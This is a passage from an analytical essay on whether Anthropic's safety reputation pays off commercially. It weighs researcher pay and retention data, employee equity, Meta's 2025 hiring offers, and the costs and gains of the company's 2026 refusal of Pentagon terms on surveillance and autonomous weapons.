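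List and Momeni attribute their result to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good in one way allow themselves to do wrong in another. An AI researcher who feels virtuous for working at a careful company might be less careful about checking results. But Hedblom and colleagues found that social responsibility messages made their existing workers produce more without lowering quality. List took part in both projects, so the conflict isn't between rival groups of researchers. The difference may depend on the task or on how the employer presents its good works.

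Workers may also respond badly if they think their employer is doing good only to get more out of them. In a field experiment reported in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier (2021) found that charitable incentives could backfire when the company used them as a tool to increase effort, especially if it made the donations depend on performance. The effect was strongest among workers who did not care about the charity. In their 2017 working paper on an experiment with an Italian firm, they suggested that such workers treat the donations purely as a signal of what the company is like. An AI company that restricts a product to impress recruits may therefore harm itself if the recruits notice its motive.

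### From data entry to AI research

None of these studies can show how much pay an AI researcher would give up. The Mechanical Turk workers gave up less than 2 cents each. The same percentage of a $1 million salary would be about $110,000, but the percentage people will give up may change with income. A researcher who is already rich has less use for the money and may give up a larger share of their salary. Another may hesitate to give up $110,000 that they could donate to charity, for example to buy mosquito nets.

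The freelancers also knew almost nothing about their employers beyond a short message. AI researchers can ask friends who work at a company what it is like, and they may stay for years if they join. An undeserved reputation should therefore save employers less on pay in AI than in data entry, while a deserved one might save them more.

Researchers' opinions of Anthropic also differ much more than people's opinions of a gift to charity. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may demand extra pay to help build it, or refuse at any price. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to cause such a disaster. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Anthropic might have to pay more to hire people with these views than a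 company that worried them less would.

### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta's expensive attempt to hire researchers from other AI companies in the summer of 2025 tested their loyalty. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, Burleigh (2025) reported Amodei's account that many of his staff had turned down Meta's offers and that some wouldn't talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

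In a Big Technology Podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said he had told the whole company that it would not match individual offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate over it. He thought it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick that person. He said Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", by which he meant commitment to the mission.

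An insincere company might also have refused to match the offers, because refusing was cheaper as long as most of the staff stayed. Matching ten offers of $100 million would have cost $1 billion, when Anthropic had raised a little less than $20 billion in total. Under a system of equal pay, it would also have owed similar raises to everyone else at the same levels.

The employees' choices are more informative because turning down $100 million is a much larger sacrifice than bidding low for a day of data entry. But Amodei did not say how many people had firm offers or what the terms were, and he had an interest in making his staff sound loyal. Commitment to the mission also may not mean approval of restraint. *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025) described the mission that inspired them to stay as creating cutting-edge AI, which could excite an employee who doesn't care much about safety. An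 employee could also have stayed because they disliked the idea of working for Meta.

### Equity or conviction

Anthropic's staff also had shares in a company whose value was rising quickly. Burleigh's article in Fortune's Chinese edition put Anthropic's valuation at $61.5 billion in August 2025. Shibu reported that the company was close to raising money at $170 billion, and Fore put its market value at $1.35 trillion after it went public. The table shows how a stake worth $10 million at the lowest of these valuations would have grown if the company had issued no new shares.

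| Valuation | Company | Employee's stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $61.5 billion | $10 million |
| Funding round then under negotiation | $170 billion | $28 million |
| After the public offering in November 2026 | $1.35 trillion | $220 million |

In practice the gains would have been smaller, since new shares reduce each existing holder's portion of the company. People who leave can usually keep the shares they have already earned, so only their unvested shares, which they would receive by staying, give them a reason to turn down another job.

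An Anthropic employee with $10 million in unvested shares might get a $100 million offer from Meta. Anthropic's value would have to rise tenfold, to $615 billion, for the shares alone to match the offer. If the employee saw a one in ten chance of that and otherwise expected no change, the shares would be worth $19 million on average. An employee who stayed would then be giving up $81 million, and so must put a very high value on something else about Anthropic.

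A tenfold rise may have seemed much more likely to employees. Amodei said on the podcast that revenue had grown from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and had reached perhaps $4.5 billion by July 2025. An employee who expected this growth to continue could have stayed for the money. Someone with $50 million in unvested shares didn't need to be so optimistic, because the $170 billion round would have raised their value to $138 million. Equity therefore explains the choices of senior staff with large holdings better than those of recent hires.

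Fore reports that the average employee's stake was eventually worth more than $40 million at the initial share price. An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, had at least $100 million each, as much as Meta's reported offers. But nobody knew this in 2025, so these gains aren't evidence of why people stayed. It is also hard to separate conviction from greed, because anyone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has a reason both to worry about it and to want shares in a company that builds it.

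Anthropic has used job interviews to test whether candidates care more about safety or the value of their shares. One candidate told Mills that an interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees said this question had not always been part of the interview. The question shows that Anthropic worries about recruits' motives, but a candidate who wants the shares can easily give the expected answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews, so the question is unlikely to surprise them. A candidate who admitted caring about the stock wrote online that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

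### How to measure what AI researchers would give up

Stern's method would suit AI researchers well, because many of them get offers from several companies. An economist could model the pay that company *j* offers researcher *i* as

payᵢⱼ = abilityᵢ − d × safetyⱼ + other job featuresⱼ.

Comparing offers to the same researcher removes the effect of ability, so *d* is the discount for working at a careful company. If Anthropic offers someone $900,000 and a careless but otherwise identical company offers $1 million, *d* is $100,000. The offers would have to include shares at a realistic value, which is easier now that Anthropic's shares have a market price. Few companies are otherwise identical, so an economist would also need to adjust for differences in computing power, colleagues and freedom to publish.

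A choice experiment like the one for technology buyers would also work, with imaginary jobs instead of vendors. The job descriptions should cover the employer's restraint and its fair treatment of staff separately, since Burbano's workers seemed to infer one kind of good behavior from another. The results should include how the answers vary as well as the average. If half of researchers would give up $200,000 for a careful employer and the other half would give up nothing, the average is $100,000, but a company that has to hire from both halves at equal pay can't save anything on wages.

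## What hiring and retention figures show about Anthropic

A company may also save money when its employees approve of it, because fewer of them leave. When a researcher leaves, the company has to find a replacement and loses what the researcher knew about its models. Anthropic retains staff better than OpenAI does and hires many people from competitors. It is much harder to tell how much of this is due to its safety reputation.

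### How many people stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that uses software to track people's careers, published the best-known figures in May 2025. For each company, it calculated the two-year retention rate, which is the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. The last column of the table converts this into the share who would leave each year if people left at a steady rate.

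| Company | Two-year retention rate | Equivalent yearly departures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire took its dates from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update when they change jobs. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division as a separate company, so the 64% covers all of Meta, including many people who don't work on AI. Profiles also don't show whether someone quit or lost their job, so layoffs lower a company's retention rate as much as resignations do.

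Anthropic leads DeepMind in retention by only two percentage points, and its early group of hires was small. Those hires joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson (2025) in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. If SignalFire's group contained 85 people, 68 of them stayed, and two more departures would have erased the lead. The usual margin of error for a group of this size is about nine points either way. That range includes DeepMind's rate but not OpenAI's, so Anthropic's 13-point lead over OpenAI is much less likely to be due to chance.

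Anthropic's early staff left almost as often as DeepMind's staff did, which counts against the idea that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit and keep people. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, so a careful employer should have found them particularly easy to keep.

But DeepMind's retention rate may be high for reasons that have little to do with loyalty. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described reports that DeepMind was barring some researchers from joining a competitor for six to 12 months after they left, while still paying their salaries. This makes leaving less attractive, and a researcher on paid leave may still appear on LinkedIn as an employee.

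OpenAI's retention rate may be low partly because its leaders left and took people with them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, each started an AI company, and Murati hired 20 people from OpenAI before announcing hers. OpenAI reportedly offered some staff bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining Sutskever. Anthropic has so far avoided such a split, and its seven founders still share control.

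### Moves between competitors

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor.

Size could explain some of this imbalance. Suppose one company has 2,000 engineers and another has 500. Each loses 10% of its engineers in a year, and half of those who leave join the other company. Then 100 engineers move to the smaller company and 25 to the larger one, a ratio of four to one, even though neither company is more attractive. SignalFire does not mention a correction for size in its note on methods, but it acknowledged that some movement was to be expected between a fashionable start-up and DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team.

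Company size is unlikely to explain the whole ratio. If engineers at both companies were equally willing to switch, DeepMind would need about 11 times as many engineers as Anthropic to produce a ratio of 11 to one. Engineers probably did prefer Anthropic in those years, though the ratio doesn't show why.

SignalFire suggested that the figures reflect Anthropic's tolerance for unconventional thinkers, the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working arrangements and career paths that don't force people into management. It also thought that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use, and that Claude was becoming a favorite among them. SignalFire didn't include safety among its reasons, but Nolan added it when reporting the same figures, citing Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

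### What Anthropic's recruiter said

Two months after its report, SignalFire gave a different main reason for Anthropic's success. *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) called the company's mission its strongest advantage and said most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. SignalFire produced the article with Nick Lewis, who led Anthropic's worldwide recruitment for sales and related jobs. The retention rate was still 80%, so the new explanation seems to have come from Lewis, not from new data.

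Lewis talks to candidates and may well know what attracts them. But a recruiter is paid to make an employer look attractive, and it's more flattering to say that people come for the mission than for the shares. The same applies to Dario Amodei, who in March 2026 credited the mission with keeping staff, according to AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits ‘Mission’ for Staff Retention*.

Even if Lewis is right, the staff who refused Meta's offers may have been committed to Anthropic's mission without approving of restraint. SignalFire described that mission as ensuring that the world "safely transforms through AI".

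The article's introduction also reports that candidates accepted 88% of Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95% of its offers for sales-side jobs. SignalFire gave no source for these rates and no equivalent rates for competitors, so it's hard to know whether they are unusual.

A company can also raise its acceptance rate by not making offers to people who would refuse them. Lewis said that every candidate has a culture interview, and that Anthropic rejects even very talented people who don't care about its mission. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates with the right skills would accept an offer. If the interview screens out 20 of the other 30, Anthropic makes 80 offers and 70 people accept, a rate of about 88%. Without the interview, the rate would be 70%, but the same 70 people would join.

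The higher acceptance rate for sales-side jobs doesn't fit well with the idea that fear of AI brings people to Anthropic, since that fear has been most associated with researchers. But researchers tend to get more offers from other AI companies, which would lower their acceptance rate however much they admired Anthropic.

More recent applicants have had an obvious financial reason to apply. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells interview practice, thought paying for coaching made sense for someone whose salary would rise by $200,000. At that time, a little over 60 of Anthropic's more than 500 open jobs were in AI research and engineering, so company-wide hiring figures are becoming a less reliable guide to researchers.

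### How growth inflates Zeki's ratios

More recent figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, cover only technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki compiled the data from public information in August 2026 and left out managers, interns and customer-facing staff. It may have missed people who don't publish their job details.

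Zeki calculated how many people each company hired for every one who left. In 2025 this ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose a company starts the year with *N* people, hires *H* and loses *D*. Its growth rate is *g* = (*H* − *D*)/*N*, and its attrition, the share of staff it loses, is *a* = *D*/*N*. It follows that

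H / D = 1 + g / a.

If a company loses 10% of its staff in a year and grows by 20%, its ratio of hires to departures is 3. With 150% growth and the same losses, the ratio would be 16, though its staff would be no more loyal. According to the news site OODA Loop, SignalFire similarly warned against expecting Meta and Google to grow as fast as young companies.

Zeki also reported that research and engineering staff had grown by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = *g* / (ratio − 1), so the implied attrition is

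- Anthropic: 152% / 21 ≈ 7%
- OpenAI: 97% / 4.7 ≈ 21%

Faster growth explains only part of Anthropic's advantage. If Anthropic had kept its 7% attrition but grown only as fast as OpenAI, its ratio would have been about 14 instead of 22, still well above OpenAI's 5.7.

These estimates are approximate because they combine ratios for 2025 with average growth since 2022. Anthropic's growth can be checked against its total headcount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that headcount rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. That is growth of about 169% a year, which would put attrition at 8%. The estimate for OpenAI is less certain, but its attrition would be as low as Anthropic's only if its technical staff had grown by just 34% in 2025.

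The ratios can even rank companies wrongly on retention. Zeki found that the number of technical staff across the sector grew by 23% a year. If Meta grew at that rate, its ratio of 3 would imply attrition of about 12%, well below OpenAI's 21%, although OpenAI has the higher ratio.

Growth also lowers the attrition rate if people rarely leave in their first year. If 2% of new staff left within a year, compared with 20% of everyone else, a company where 63% of staff were new would lose about 9% of its staff in a year, while one where 20% were new would lose about 16%. Anthropic is probably close to the first case. The investor Paul Kedrosky put its median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

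SignalFire's two-year rate avoids this problem because it follows each person for the same length of time. But SignalFire's next annual report (2026) did not update the rate, and no later figure seems to have been published. A new figure would be far more reliable because Anthropic added about 850 people in 2023 and 2024, and nearly all of those hires have now passed the two-year mark.

In the 2026 report, engineers at 12 large technology companies had attrition of about 9%. Compared with that, Anthropic's 7% to 11% looks ordinary and OpenAI's 18% to 21% looks high. But AI researchers get more tempting offers than most engineers do, so ordinary attrition may be an achievement for an AI company.

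Better retention could also be valuable. If Anthropic had 1,000 researchers and lost 7% of them a year instead of 21%, it would have 140 fewer to replace each year. If each replacement cost $1 million, that would save $140 million a year. Only the part of the saving that comes from restraint belongs in B, so B depends heavily on why people stay.

### Other reasons to join and stay

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan why people were leaving. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, but did not mention safety.

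Departures from DeepMind are also only weak evidence that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit. Of those who left in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta isn't known for restraint, yet it attracted almost as many as Anthropic.

Employees' shares are probably the most important alternative explanation for Anthropic's retention. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion. Employees had expected large gains for some time. According to SightsIn Plus, when Anthropic let them sell shares at a $350 billion valuation in early 2026, investors offered up to $6 billion but could not spend it all because too few employees wanted to sell. Employees who expected such gains would also have had a strong reason to stay until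 their remaining shares vested.

Anthropic's pay is also high. Its personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, at least 60% of it in shares. Even divided among the 5,300 people it employed in September, that is almost $600,000 each for six months. Staff paid this much may still be accepting less than they could earn elsewhere. OpenAI also offered shares before going public but lost staff faster, so shares alone don't explain the difference in retention unless people expected Anthropic's to rise more.

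Researchers may also want to work for whichever company is winning. In June, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that DeepMind's models had lost the top places on leaderboards and that the company was releasing models more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. This motive fits the timing of the departures better than safety does, because Anthropic was already known for caution in 2023, when DeepMind was hiring 12 people for every one it lost.

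Claude itself may attract engineers, as SignalFire suggested. The appeal of the product is hard to separate from the appeal of momentum, because a company with the best coding model will usually also seem to be winning.

DeepMind's publication rules gave some researchers a reason to leave. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's hiring and retention got worse around the same time. Stern found that scientists often accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. But the rules can't explain why someone who left DeepMind chose Anthropic over OpenAI or a university.

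People also follow friends and colleagues to new employers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon did the same. Counting these moves as three separate judgments about Anthropic would probably overstate the evidence.

The best evidence that Anthropic's safety reputation helps it hire concerns safety researchers. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, wrote that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. These researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, may admire Anthropic's restraint. But they may also want good colleagues and plenty of computing power for their research, which an insincere company could provide.

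### How to tell the explanations apart

The competing explanations make different predictions about who will leave and when.

| Explanation | Who should be least likely to leave | Effect of being able to sell shares |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reputation | People who worry most about AI risk | Small |
| Shares | People with the most valuable unvested shares | More departures, especially among early hires |
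| Momentum | Most staff, as long as Anthropic is ahead | Small |
| Liking for Claude | Engineers who use it every day | Small |
| DeepMind's publication rules | Former DeepMind staff who can now publish more | Small |

The simplest test would be an exit survey in which an independent researcher asks people why they left and promises not to show individual answers to their old or new employers. The survey should also include people who stayed and people who turned down offers, since those who leave Anthropic may be the people who cared least about its mission or were most disappointed by the company.

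Retention figures for each team would also help. If Anthropic keeps alignment researchers much better than OpenAI does, but loses salespeople and ordinary engineers just as often, its safety work is probably part of the reason. If it has the same advantage in every team, employees' shares or the company's momentum would be a more likely explanation. Company-wide averages can hide large differences between teams. DeepMind had a two-year retention rate of 78%, but 13 of the 29 people who wrote its AlphaFold2 paper have since left.

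The stock market listing on November 19, 2026, offers another test, because staff who stayed for the money will eventually be able to sell their shares. That day, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Two and a half weeks later, it is too early to know whether they will happen.

The effect may also be gradual. In August, Anthropic was considering longer-than-usual lockups, periods when existing shareholders can't sell, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. It was also discussing whether to make all employees sell on preset schedules, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*. Either measure could spread departures over many months, though a few people may not wait. Jacob Coxon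 gave up equity when he resigned over safety in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

Analysts should judge departures after the listing by where people go, because a departure by itself won't prove that someone had stayed only for the money. Someone with $40 million may retire, or may leave to fund safety research they had wanted to do all along. A move to a higher-paying competitor would suggest that money mattered, while a move to a safety charity would suggest conviction.

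Comparing people who joined at slightly different times would be more informative. Suppose two researchers each received shares worth $1 million when they joined, one at a valuation of $170 billion and the other at $350 billion. At $1.35 trillion, ignoring any new shares, the first researcher's shares would be worth about $7.9 million and the second's about $3.9 million. If people like the first researcher are no more likely than people like the second to stay until their shares vest, the size of the gain probably isn't what keeps them.

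## What Anthropic's refusals and delays cost and earned

Sales and hiring figures give only a rough idea of what a safety reputation is worth. Particular refusals are easier to judge, because Anthropic's executives have said, in one case under oath, what the company stood to lose. A refusal's value as evidence depends more on what the company expected to lose than on what it actually lost.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

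US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept these two. Neither side disputes these facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

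On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He would also bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Two days later, Dario Amodei publicly replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

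On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation in early March was narrower. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said it applied only to work on defense contracts.

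Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked all three measures in late March, and in August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided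 by November 20.

Under the current rulings, Anthropic has lost the military's business, but it can still compete for work at civilian agencies and sell to military contractors for their non-military work.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Until Hegseth's threat, Anthropic would probably have lost only the Pentagon's own business by refusing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which suggests he had accepted this possibility. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 1% of what Anthropic was earning at the end of 2025.

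The business Anthropic hoped to win later was worth more. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports what three executives told the California court in March. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs public sector sales, said that annual revenue from government customers had quadrupled between December and January. Anthropic had expected it to reach several billion dollars within five years.

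Giving in could also have cost Anthropic money, because some of its staff had joined believing it would refuse this kind of request. If 200 researchers had quit and each had cost $1 million to replace, the company would have lost more than it earned from the Pentagon in a year. So before February 24, even a company that cared only about money could have refused.

Taken literally, Hegseth's threat would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. All three work for the military, sell Claude to their customers and rent Anthropic much of its computing power. Anthropic's leaders had three days to consider the threat, and they still refused.

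Anthropic's leaders may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out his threat. Fortune reported that most legal experts thought the law did not let him cut off a company's ordinary commercial business. He had also called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and had threatened in the same meeting both to ban it as a danger and to commandeer it as a necessity, so he may have seemed to be bargaining. The talks continued after the designation. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

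The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely Anthropic's leaders thought the threat was. Suppose they were sure to lose $150 million a year in Pentagon business by refusing, and saw a 30% chance of losing another $3 billion. The expected loss would be $1.05 billion. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so if both kinds of revenue were equally profitable, it would take about 4.4 million new subscribers to make up the loss. No company could count on that many people signing up out of admiration. If the leaders saw only a 3% chance, the expected loss would be $240 million, and a million new subscribers would make up for it.

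Even the larger figure understates the risk, because a company that loses its main suppliers of computing power may not survive to benefit from its reputation. A cautious company that was insincere about safety would give up a lot of expected profit to avoid even a small chance of this.

### What Anthropic lost

The table shows the losses that Anthropic's executives described in March, soon after the government acted.

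| Business affected | Amount | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Anthropic expected to lose it immediately |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected sales | The partner switched to a competitor's model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
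| One contract | $15 million | The customer paused it |
| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | The customer cut it to $5 million |
| All of Anthropic's business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Possible loss |

The specific items add up to about $450 million, much of it business Anthropic had not yet won. The estimate of billions was a forecast by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. He allowed for the chance that some customers would interpret the government's orders more broadly than others. He also thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

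The executives had a reason to choose high numbers, because a court is more likely to act quickly if a company faces serious harm. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reported that the company's lawyers told Judge Lin about the possible loss of billions the day after it sued, while asking her for a fast decision. But lying under oath is a crime, and some of the claims were specific enough for the government to check. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, but it also thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

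More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, called "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. They were worried about their own relations with the government, and probably few of them objected to Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons. The financial technology company said it was unwilling to commit to more spending on Claude because of the situation with the Pentagon. A safety reputation is worth much less to a bank if the refusal that earned it also makes the vendor look politically risky.

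The General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI service on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury, the State Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and several other agencies began removing Claude within days. Lin's order of March 26 limited the damage, so Anthropic probably lost less than Rao had feared.

Anthropic has not published the final cost. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic was more cautious in its prospectus, where it warned that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan reported that it also told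 investors customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contractual protections. A loss of $3 billion would have been only about 8% of what Anthropic could otherwise have earned in the first nine months of 2026.

### What Anthropic gained

Consumers liked the refusal much more than companies did. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on February 28, the day after Trump's order. A CNN report carried by KQ2, a local television station, quoted a spokesperson who said sign-ups had reached a record as the dispute intensified. By early March, Claude had over 60% more active free users than at the start of the year and four times as many daily sign-ups, according to Fortune (2026). Some of this growth must have come before the dispute became famous.

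Much of the enthusiasm came from anger at OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% the next day. Users shared instructions for deleting their ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. Anthropic had made switching easier that Friday by launching a feature that imports a user's history from other chatbots.

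New free users bring in little money unless they start to pay. If a million people had joined and 5% of them had bought a $20 monthly subscription, Anthropic would have earned $12 million a year, less than a tenth of the Pentagon revenue. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it would need to win more business customers to recover its losses.

Business adoption rose, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index in April. But the index ignores contract size, so it would barely change if Anthropic lost a few defense contractors. An aircraft manufacturer had far more to fear from the Pentagon than a small software company that liked Anthropic's stand.

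The refusal may have helped with hiring too. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the California court arguing that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the dangers of AI. Researchers who will do this for another company may be more willing to work there. A rise in job applications would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, and its shares were attractive even to people who did not care about the issue of autonomous weapons.

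### Whether the refusal was good publicity

The government was among the first to call the refusal a publicity exercise. Michael wrote in March that Anthropic was exploiting the negotiations for its "own public relations", and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, is friendlier to Anthropic. It accepts that the position did the company real harm, but argues that the market rewarded the refusal because everyone could see it, and cites the rise in valuation.

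That rise in valuation doesn't show much about the effect of publicity, because revenue grew almost as much. Anthropic's valuation grew by about 154% between the two funding rounds, and its quarterly revenue grew by about 145% between the first and second quarters. Investors would have paid more for a company growing this fast whether or not it had argued with the Pentagon. Publicity may have contributed to the revenue, but better models did too.

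The usual reply is that nobody would risk a company for a week of good headlines. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told the Inquirer that Anthropic had stood by its ethics despite "potentially crippling policy responses". Rao told the court that if the government's actions stood, their effect would be "almost impossible to reverse". Both spoke after the event, but Hegseth had spelled out most of the danger three days before the deadline.

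The gain was also much harder to predict than the loss. Hegseth had said that other vendors were available, so Anthropic could have guessed that a competitor would take its place. It couldn't have known that so many users would punish the competitor, particularly since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's position before signing the deal. If OpenAI had also refused, Anthropic would have gained far fewer customers.

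The timing of the refusal is less conclusive. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025, before the press took an interest. A company that wanted only publicity could have made the dispute public much earlier. But Amodei also campaigned publicly during the negotiations. He published a long essay in January that discussed AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave the New York Times an interview on the subject in February.

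Lin found that the government punished Anthropic mainly for what it had said in public, and that the private talks had been respectful throughout. If she is right, Anthropic might have kept its two restrictions, lost the contract and avoided most of the other harm by staying quiet. A company might speak out either from principle or for attention. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim and thought the refusal itself gave the Pentagon reasonable grounds for concern.

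However, what Anthropic believed when it refused matters more for judging its sincerity than which court is right. Hegseth had tied the punishment to the contract terms, so Anthropic had good reason to think it could avoid the punishment by signing. An insincere company might also have refused before February 24. Refusing after that date is much better evidence of sincerity, unless Anthropic's leaders were confident that Hegseth was bluffing. Their messages to one another from those three days would be the best evidence of whether they were.

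### Political backlash

The dispute also showed that a safety reputation can lose a company money as well as earn it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company thought it might face investigations, enforcement that competitors in a similar position would escape, or worse treatment when the government awarded contracts or granted visas to its staff.

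The expected cost of any later refusal should include these possibilities. An act that pleases customers but angers the government may have a negative commercial gain (B) overall. For example, if a refusal attracted $50 million of new business but lost the company $80 million in government contracts, B would be −$30 million. An insincere company would not make that refusal even if the refusal itself cost nothing.

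Anthropic told investors that it nevertheless expected to continue speaking out and supporting political groups. This is mild evidence that it values something besides winning contracts. But its advocacy could also benefit the company if it led to laws that Anthropic was well placed to follow. Democrats won both houses of Congress a week after the filing became public, and if Anthropic expected this, it might have thought its political position would soon improve.

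### Models held back or released to few customers

Amodei has described the cost of delaying the first Claude in 2022 only in hindsight, but there is more evidence about the limited release of Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model for defensive cybersecurity. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries were taking part by June. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of the same class that anyone could use. Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class.

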